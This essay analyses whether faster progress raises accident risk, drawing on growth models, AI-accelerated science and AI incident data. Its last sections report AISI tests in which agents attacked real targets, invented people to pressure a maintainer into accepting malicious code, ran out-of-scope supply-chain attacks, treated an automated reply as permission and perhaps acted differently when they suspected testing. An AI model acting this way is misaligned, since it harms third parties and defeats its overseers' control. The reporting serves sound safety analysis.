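Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk, the danger of a first use, by assuming that the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). If progress doubles in speed, the yearly hazard rises by a factor of 2^ζ, but the same amount of progress takes half as long, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). The table shows this change for twofold and tenfold increases in speed.

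| ζ | Total transition risk at twice the speed | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 times | 0.3 times |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 10 times |

When ζ is 1, the chance of disaster at each step doesn't depend on how quickly the steps follow one another. Bostrom's urn of inventions works this way if the draws are independent. A hundred draws, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, carry the same total risk whether they take a decade or a century. Slowing down would therefore only postpone the remaining risk, unless the draws stopped altogether.

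There are several reasons to suspect that ζ is above 1. Extra researchers can't speed up some safety work, such as watching for harm that appears years after exposure. When development speeds up and this work doesn't, more inventions come into use before anyone has finished checking them.

New technologies may also interact with each other. Ten technologies in development at once form 45 possible pairs, while 100 form 4,950. If the danger came mainly from unexpected interactions between pairs, having ten times as many technologies would multiply the yearly risk by about 110, so ζ would be about 2.

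Faster progress can also add risk by bringing more designs into use before engineers learn of a flaw. Suppose a flaw shows up two years after first use and is easy to avoid in later designs once known. If a new design appears every five years, only the first has the flaw. If five appear each year, another ten may be in use before anyone notices. Even two years was not enough for the nuclear industry to act on the warning from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before the accident at Three Mile Island.

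But ζ could also be below 1, because some safety measures protect against many risks at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs much the same whether one laboratory or ten are doing dangerous experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society is making the best use of safety measures, a brief acceleration reduces total transition risk as long as:

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1)

β measures how strongly sacrifices for safety reduce the hazard, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The formula applies when γ is above 1. If β and γ are both 2, the threshold is 3, so acceleration could help even if ζ were well above 1.

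This threshold is probably too generous. The model assumes that a single sacrifice reduces every current risk by the same proportion, which fits wastewater monitoring but not safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and say the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous. They don't estimate ζ from data.

A later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is usually positive and may well be high. According to a passage from it in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, so there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to grow. But if there is any state risk, the safest growth rate is still above zero.

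An invented example shows how the two risks combine. Suppose state risk is 0.1% a year, and transition risk is 0.025% a year at today's speed and grows with the square of the speed (ζ = 2). The table gives the risk from making the amount of progress that would take ten years at today's speed.

| Speed | Years taken | State risk | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
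| Today's | 10 | 1% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Twice | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Four times | 2.5 | 0.25% | 1% | 1.25% |
| Ten times | 1 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Here doubling the speed of progress is the safest choice, but multiplying it by ten is more dangerous than halving it. The safest speed depends on the numbers, but there always is one if ζ is above 1 and both kinds of risk exist. So we can infer little from evidence that somewhat faster growth would be safer about the risk of squeezing a century of progress into a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts AI will do.

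### Whether richer societies buy safety

The argument from state risk works only if the hazard eventually falls, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect this. In the 1950s the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Others later applied the idea to pollution, and road deaths per person have followed a similar curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think existential risk could follow a Kuznets curve too.

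In their model, a society chooses what share of its possible consumption, x, to enjoy. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is:

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

The simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology doubles what people can consume and they consume all of it, the hazard doubles. If they keep their consumption where it was, the share they consume, x, falls by half, and so does the hazard. The hazard falls in the second case because β is larger than α. If it weren't, people could never make the world safer without becoming poorer.

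Whether people choose to pay for safety depends on how rich they are. Poor people gain a lot from extra consumption and have a less comfortable future to lose. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. If γ is 2, for instance, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was.

If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much better extra consumption can make life, and the society eventually gives up enough consumption for the hazard to fall exponentially. The total risk over time is then finite, so the society has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly to keep the total risk finite, and if γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they regard as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

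The decision-maker in the simulation discounts the future by 2% a year, so the result doesn't require unusual concern for distant generations. It does eventually require very large sacrifices, with consumption growing by only 0.8% a year in the long run although technology would allow 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the real sacrifice was much larger, because regulation also costs money and many precautions against smaller disasters also reduce existential risk. Low spending today is also consistent with the simulation, because the decision-maker sacrifices nothing before the hazard peaks.

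According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier draft of the model made consumption the driver of risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. He also doubted that more safety work would be enough to control those risks, or that real societies would behave as well as the model assumed.

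Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the 2024 version survives this criticism. It does answer the first objection, because technology now raises the hazard directly. The second is harder to answer, because they assume that β is larger than α. That assumption seems reasonable for reactors, where money can buy better containment, but less clearly so for mirror bacteria.

The doubt about real behaviour seems the most serious. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional economic standards. One commenter in a forum discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that countries may spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. The United States was the richest country in the world when it kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air,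 which supports this argument.

This problem may be smaller for accidents than for war, because nobody wants an accident and rivals sometimes share safety information. But a government afraid of falling behind may still accept a higher chance of an accident to move faster.

The wealth effect also depends on the kind of harm an accident causes. It applies to accidents that kill people, because richer people will pay a larger share of their income to stay alive. But in standard economic models it disappears for accidents that only reduce everyone's consumption by a fixed percentage, because rich and poor people would give up the same share of their income to avoid, say, a 10% loss.

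### When safety can't keep up

So far the calculations for state risk have assumed that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on its own fixed schedule. The danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k after t years, while safety measures divide it by (1 + t)². The hazard is therefore:

δ = (1 + t)^k / (1 + t)² = (1 + t)^(k−2)

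A higher k means faster technological progress. The total risk is finite if k is below 1, but if k is 1 or more, it is infinite and a catastrophe is eventually certain. The table uses the same formula but divides the hazard by ten, so that it starts at a less extreme 10% a year.

| k | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no progress) | 91% | 90% |
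| 0.5 | 84% | 82% |
| 1 | 63% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0 |

With k at 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but not fast enough. Stopping technological progress is the safest choice in this example because safety keeps improving without it. This is the opposite of the earlier result, and the only important change is that people can't speed up safety improvements.

Real safety measures fall somewhere between the two cases. A richer and more technologically advanced society can develop vaccines faster, but it may not negotiate treaties or train experienced inspectors much faster. Even if AI speeds up research on dangerous technologies and research on protections against them equally, treaty negotiations and inspector training may not keep up.

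Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies a similar model to AI development, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Half of the hazard comes from operating an AI system of a given capability and half from advancing to a stronger one. Research builds up safety knowledge, which makes all later systems less dangerous. The scenario is based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of development at full speed. Gan stresses that these judgments are not measurements and cites other forecasts that are much lower.

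If safety research achieves nothing, slowing AI development can make a catastrophe more likely. In one version, a rule cuts the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable, so development takes 30 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The early models are not very dangerous, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so developers later pass through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. Gan warns that an early pause could also raise the risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed (ζ above 1), because developers would catch up very quickly afterwards.

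In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the computing power for capability research is moved into safety research. This drop depends on how productive the safety research is. Gan set that productivity to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to about 40%, so the large benefit is partly built into the model. The model shows that a delay can raise or lower the risk, depending on what people do with the time.

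### How much risk is worth taking

Faster progress also makes people richer and healthier, so minimising risk isn't the only reasonable goal. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much existential risk people should accept for these benefits. The newsletter article *When technology goes bad* explains the basic choice in his models. Each innovation makes people richer by a constant proportion but has a small chance of killing everyone, so the decision depends on how people weigh material goods against being alive.

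In a simplified example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI progress is then worth the risk, because the 10% gain in consumption matters more to them than the 1% drop in their chance of survival. As they get richer, the value of life rises relative to consumption. They should stop AI progress when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

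If γ is 1, they reach this point after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. They would then accept a one-off risk of no more than 14% even for unlimited wealth, because it could make life only about a sixth better than it is now.

According to *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!), Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) reaches similarly cautious conclusions when people are strongly averse to risk. But it makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. People who expect to die anyway might accept some risk of extinction in exchange for a lower risk of dying from disease.

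In the earlier model's terms, Jones implicitly sets ζ to 1. Reaching a given level of technology faster then doesn't change the total risk, so the question is where to stop. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that existing studies of this trade-off treat stagnation as perfectly safe.

A society can also invent a technology quickly but adopt it slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast to adopt a technology when people are still learning whether it is dangerous. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows with productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because it would do more damage if it turned out to be dangerous.

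The benefit of waiting comes from what people learn. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous and that, if it is, a serious problem has a 10% chance of appearing each year. After ten years without a problem, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 26%. Companies may not wait that long if other people would bear much of the harm, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt such technologies inefficiently without regulation. Their main concern is misuse, but the same reasoning applies to accidents, though less well when the first serious problem could be a catastrophe.

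Slow adoption is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. They say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, progress reduces risk largely by bringing forward the time when people are willing to regulate strictly.

Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* examines whether faster science is still worthwhile if it helps people create deadly pandemics. It compares gains in income and health with forecasts of the harm from engineered pathogens. The expected benefits of science easily exceed the harm if one ignores the possibility that a pandemic ends civilisation. Otherwise, the answer depends on whose forecast one believes and how much one values the distant future.

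In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that an engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 at about 1%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median estimate of about 0.01%.

Suppose one extra year of scientific progress is worth half a year of everyone's present welfare, but also adds one dangerous year. If the forecast risk is spread evenly over 50 years, the extra year carries a 0.02% chance of extinction according to the experts and 0.0002% according to the superforecasters. If the future is worth 100 years of present welfare, the expected loss is far smaller than the benefit on either forecast. If it is worth 10,000 years, the expected loss is two years on the experts' forecast, which outweighs the benefit, but about a week on the superforecasters'.

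Clancy mainly studies pandemics that people cause deliberately, so his results don't establish how much accident risk faster science would add. He also treats science as a whole, whereas governments can speed up some fields and not others. He suggests that it could be valuable to steer science instead of accelerating it, particularly if transformative AI may come soon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

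## Whether AI brings dangerous technologies sooner

AI Impacts wrote in 2024 that people would discover powerful technologies faster with advanced AI. This was mostly a forecast at the time, but by late 2026 there was some evidence to test it. A new technology can cause accidents on a large scale only after someone has the idea, someone makes it work in a laboratory or factory, and other people start using it. The evidence that AI speeds up these steps is strongest for ideas and weakest for wider use.

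### Ideas and proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model it hadn't released. They cover 372 groups of results, which OpenAI says include solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems.

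Nobody knows yet how many of the results are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, and it revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI has supplied versions of about 42% of the main results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted in the same article, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

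A Lean check shows that the proof in the code is valid, but not that it matches the proof in the paper. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

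The mathematicians Infobae cites think it could take months or years to understand all the new material. In mathematics, AI seems to have moved much of the delay from finding results to checking them. Although an unchecked proof is harmless, an undetected mistake in the design of a reactor or a microbe could cause an accident, especially if competitors are producing designs just as quickly.

Mathematics is also unusually easy for AI to speed up, because it needs no experiments. A proof rarely gives people a dangerous technology, though the main exception may be in software. In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. If better algorithms follow, people could use them without building anything physical, although an algorithm that is faster in theory may still be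 too slow to be useful.

The best-known biological claim is more disputed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI system, Claude, had found something resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 Claude agents had searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out 20 genes for closer study. Anthropic says this would take an expert weeks or months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

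Nobody knows what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team identified the same sequences in 2022 but hadn't published them. He had used Claude extensively in his research and suspects that Claude may have drawn on his files, but he has no proof, as he told elDiarioAR in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*.

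Whether AI speeds up discovery depends on how much earlier a result arrives than it would have without AI. Even if Claude found the sequences independently, Mestre's account suggests that other biologists would soon have read about them anyway. Amodei said a Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. The search was very fast, but it may not have brought the discovery forward by much.

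### Making ideas work

An experiment in protein design provides better evidence about physical work, because two independent firms made and tested the proteins. In 2026 Anthropic asked two of its models to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. The models found binders for 14 of the 15 targets, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*. When the models worked on all the targets in one session, 26.7% of the better model's designs succeeded, compared with 10–15% in a typical project.

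If each design has an independent 12.5% chance of working, a team has to test 23 designs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. At 26.7%, it has to test only ten. Testing fewer designs saves money, but little time if the laboratory can test them all at once. Success rates also varied widely around the average, from 0% for some targets to 90% for others.

AI saves time mostly at the design stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* notes that designing a new binder used to take months per target, and that laboratory testing still takes weeks, whatever software is used. Suppose design took three months and testing takes one. If AI cuts design to a day, the project takes about one month instead of four, and even instant design couldn't make it more than four times as fast.

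In 2025 a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute also used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are among the simplest, and the team started from a well-studied natural one, so this falls far short of designing a new microbe from nothing.

Automation may also shorten the testing stage. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned experiments and run them in an automated laboratory, cutting the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Robots can save time by working overnight, but the time saved is limited because they can't make most cells grow much faster.

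### Reaching more users

For the number of operators to rise, a technology also has to spread beyond its inventors. The best evidence on whether AI helps technologies spread is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

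Almost everyone in the trial failed to complete the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to about 2.6 times as likely.

The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than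 the main one.

People with AI succeeded at growing cells more often than those without it (69% compared with 55%), although the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. For this kind of work, watching someone's hands in a video may help a novice more than reading instructions.

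People with AI also started more of the tasks and got further through them, even though they were no more likely to finish. A dangerous experiment can cause an accident before it is finished, so AI could lead to more accidents by encouraging people to attempt work they can't do safely. The trial doesn't show that this happens, because its main outcomes measured success rather than safety, and everyone had safety training first.

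The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find materials, which would be a serious obstacle in real life. On the other hand, most of the models dated from the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them.

Trained scientists may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, AI might affect laboratory accidents, at least at first, mainly by helping existing laboratories do more experiments, rather than by helping amateurs start. The number of laboratories would then be an even worse measure of exposure to accidents than it is now.

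### Could a century of progress fit into a decade?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in less than ten years, mainly because of how much research AI could do. The number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but companies can run as many copies of an AI researcher as their computers can support, and the computers and software are improving quickly.

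*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar case. It cites estimates that it may be feasible to run between thousands and hundreds of millions of copies of an AI able to replace a human engineer. These copies could think faster than people and share what they learn. They could also work on improving AI itself, and the better systems could then do still more research. Technologies that would otherwise have taken decades to develop could arrive at around the same time.

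The case for bottlenecks is that research also needs experiments, equipment, money and permission. A simple formula shows why these matter so much. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the time that AI can cut | AI does this part 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
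| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. Even if AI did its part instantly, that part would have to account for at least 90% of the time that research and development now take. Thinking seems unlikely to take up that much of the time in fields like medicine or nuclear power, where running trials or building plants takes years.

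People who expect very fast progress don't accept the formula's assumption that the slow part is fixed. AI might choose experiments so well that scientists need far fewer of them, or replace some with simulations. If AI makes the economy grow faster, there will also be more money for laboratories and robots. These are good objections to any confident upper limit. But robots and factories take time to build, and an experiment on the effects of ten years' exposure still takes ten years.

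Bottlenecks also protect people from some accidents much better than others, and those that delay a technology's benefits may do little to delay its dangers. A new medicine helps nobody until it has been tested in clinical trials, approved and manufactured, but a modified pathogen could start a pandemic from the laboratory where someone first made it.

For the same reason, AI would probably bring some dangerous technologies forward much more than others. New reactors and weapons that need large factories would still take years to build, but dangerous software or a small biological experiment would face far fewer obstacles. The premise would still be true where it matters if only a few fields progressed twice as fast, as long as they included the most dangerous ones.

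### Which safety work AI can speed up

The main counterargument is that AI that can help with research in general will also help with safety research. That is true of a lot of safety work, but much of the rest depends on waiting, testing or persuading people.

| Safety measure | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Choosing a design | Clinical trials, manufacturing |
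| Preventing reactor accidents | Finding combinations of failures that analysts missed | Refitting plants, inspecting the work |
| Testing laboratory staff for infection | Developing better tests | Convincing managers to use them |
| Software security | Finding flaws and writing corrections | Getting every user to install them |
| Treaties | Drafting the text, analysing data from inspections | Negotiating, building trust |

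Covid-19 vaccines show how uneven this can be. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. The United States authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Nearly all of those 11 months went on testing and manufacturing, so much faster design would have saved at most two days. AI could help more with the decades of earlier research that made that speed possible, but only if people do that research before the next outbreak.

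Some safety measures, such as weekly tests for laboratory staff, are waiting for managers to adopt them rather than for more research.

### Developing protection first

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development.

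The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall speed. Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous technology would arrive in 20 years and a good protection against it in 25. The table shows how AI could change this five-year gap.

| Scenario | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Years without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | Year 20 | Year 25 | 5 |
| AI makes all the work on both twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 12.5 | 2.5 |
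| AI makes all the work on the danger four times as fast, but only half the work on protection | Year 5 | Year 15.6 | 10.6 |
| As above, but people start work on the danger 11 years later | Year 16 | Year 15.6 | 0 |

If AI speeds up everything equally, people spend less time unprotected, for the same reason that faster progress reduces state risk. But if half the work on protection consists of trials and negotiations that AI can't shorten, the gap between the arrival of a dangerous technology and protection against it more than doubles. Delaying the technology closes the gap, but this requires people to recognise the danger early and agree to wait, as many scientists have urged with mirror bacteria.

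Protective research is also hard to separate from dangerous research. The Stanford and Arc Institute team designed viruses that kill bacteria. Doctors might use these viruses against infections that antibiotics can't cure. But a model that designs such viruses well may also help people design harmful ones, unless its developers leave the relevant data out of its training.

In biology, protection doesn't seem to be keeping up. AI now finds protein binders more reliably than most human designers, and some of those binders could become treatments. But a treatment has to go through trials, while a hazardous organism can cause an accident as soon as it exists. Measures that work against many diseases and are installed beforehand, such as better ventilation or wastewater monitoring, are more likely to keep up. They depend more on money and building work than on AI.

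The outlook is better for software, where people can test a correction on a computer and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and corrected 43 of them. AI that can write proofs in Lean could also help to show that a program for a reactor or an aircraft meets its specification. Engineers would still have to check the specification itself, because it can be wrong, as it was for the Mars Polar Lander.

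But when people can distribute software quickly, they can also spread mistakes quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to a program that protects computers from attack. The company withdrew it in less than 80 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, including some in hospitals and airports. Releasing the update to a few thousand machines first would probably have prevented most of the damage, so some safety measures are worth the time they take, even in software.

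AI companies can also influence the order in which technologies are developed by deciding what their models will help with. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it sent some questions about biology, chemistry and computer security to an older model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers quickly objected. Restricting a whole subject holds back both vaccine designers and people who might create something dangerous by mistake. Companies could give vaccine developers fuller access after checking their credentials and their laboratories' safety, but those checks would take staff and time.

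## Whether more capable AI systems have more accidents

AI can also cause accidents directly, without helping anyone invent anything. In 2026 AI systems broke into real companies' computers during tests that were supposed to be harmless. Nobody is known to have died from these accidents, so they fall far below any threshold for a catastrophe. But they provide some early evidence on whether AI accidents become more common or more harmful as systems become more capable.

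### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If someone tells an agent to break into a company's network and it does, that is misuse. If it breaks in while doing a different task its operators gave it, that is an accident, even if it lied or hid what it did, as some agents have.

It can be hard to tell what an AI system's operators authorised. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents the task of attacking a simulated network. According to OpenAI, which made one of the models, AISI didn't intend the agents to touch anything outside that network. It gave them internet access to download tools, but never told them what else they could or couldn't do online. Some of them targeted real people and organisations, which AISI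 hadn't intended but hadn't clearly prohibited. This still counts as an accident, but it was partly caused by unclear instructions.

### Why counts of incidents are not enough

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used it to count 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Nobody has a good measure of total AI use, so we can't tell from this count whether incidents per use rose or fell. If use doubled, incidents per use fell by about 22%, but if use grew by only a quarter, they rose by about 24%.

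The reports also mix accidents with misuse, such as fraud with faked voices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that also includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. One entry, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), describes how people gained access to a restricted model through a contractor. The explanation mentions a credible potential for harm but no actual harm. The event may be worth recording, but it wasn't an accident caused by a more capable AI system.

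Both collections also depend on what journalists choose to cover, and interest in AI has grown. One entry can describe a single bad answer from a chatbot or an attack that lasted several days.

### Self-driving cars

Accident rates are easier to calculate for self-driving cars, because companies know how far their cars have driven. Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, it found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

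The researchers estimated the human crash rate from police records and traffic data for the same cities. They left out motorways, where the taxis had hardly driven, and gave more weight to the areas where the taxis drove most. They also adjusted for minor human crashes that nobody reports to the police, since Waymo has to report even slight ones.

Waymo's own employees did this work, so they chose the comparison. But they published their data, and American companies must report such crashes to the federal regulator, which makes it harder to hide bad results. Another study, which Waymo employees helped to write with the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

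These results provide little evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

Self-driving cars also run the same software, so they can all fail in the same way. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they don't usually all make the same one at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets at about the same time.

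A better driving system still does much the same task, taking passengers across town, so extra capability mostly makes the journey safer. But people tend to give more capable AI agents harder tasks and more freedom, so these agents' accident rate could rise even if they became more reliable at all their earlier tasks.

### The British tests

In July 2026, AISI tested AI agents on the live internet. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it ran its challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17.

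| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The investigation found no real-world harm.

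The runs were not independent, so their results are not enough to conclude that Mythos 5 is several times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The five other models may also be unsafe, since 44 runs without an incident are compatible with an incident rate of up to about 7%.

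The tests were also unusually permissive. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within bounds. The software developer Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. The open internet access and missing filters do help explain the attacks, but some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and AISI says it hadn't expected behaviour this severe.

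AISI then built a simulation to test whether newer models would do the same. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the simulation, in which a second AI model played the outside world, so no real system was at risk. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. Many scenarios began partway through a task, with a summary of earlier work, because such summaries had played a part in the July incident.

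GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed some attacks.

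Greater skill probably explains only part of the difference in these figures. The figures combine how often a model attempts an attack with how often it succeeds, so skill alone could explain the whole difference. If two models each tried in 30% of runs, but one succeeded a fifth of the time and the other almost always, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs. But AISI found that Astra also engaged in various unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models did.

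Astra was more careful in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who read the request might have said no. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. The filters, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, were off again.

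### OpenAI's tests point the other way

OpenAI reports almost the opposite trend for the same two models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. In a safety overview, OpenAI also says Astra is much less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data when it works in a browser or an office program.

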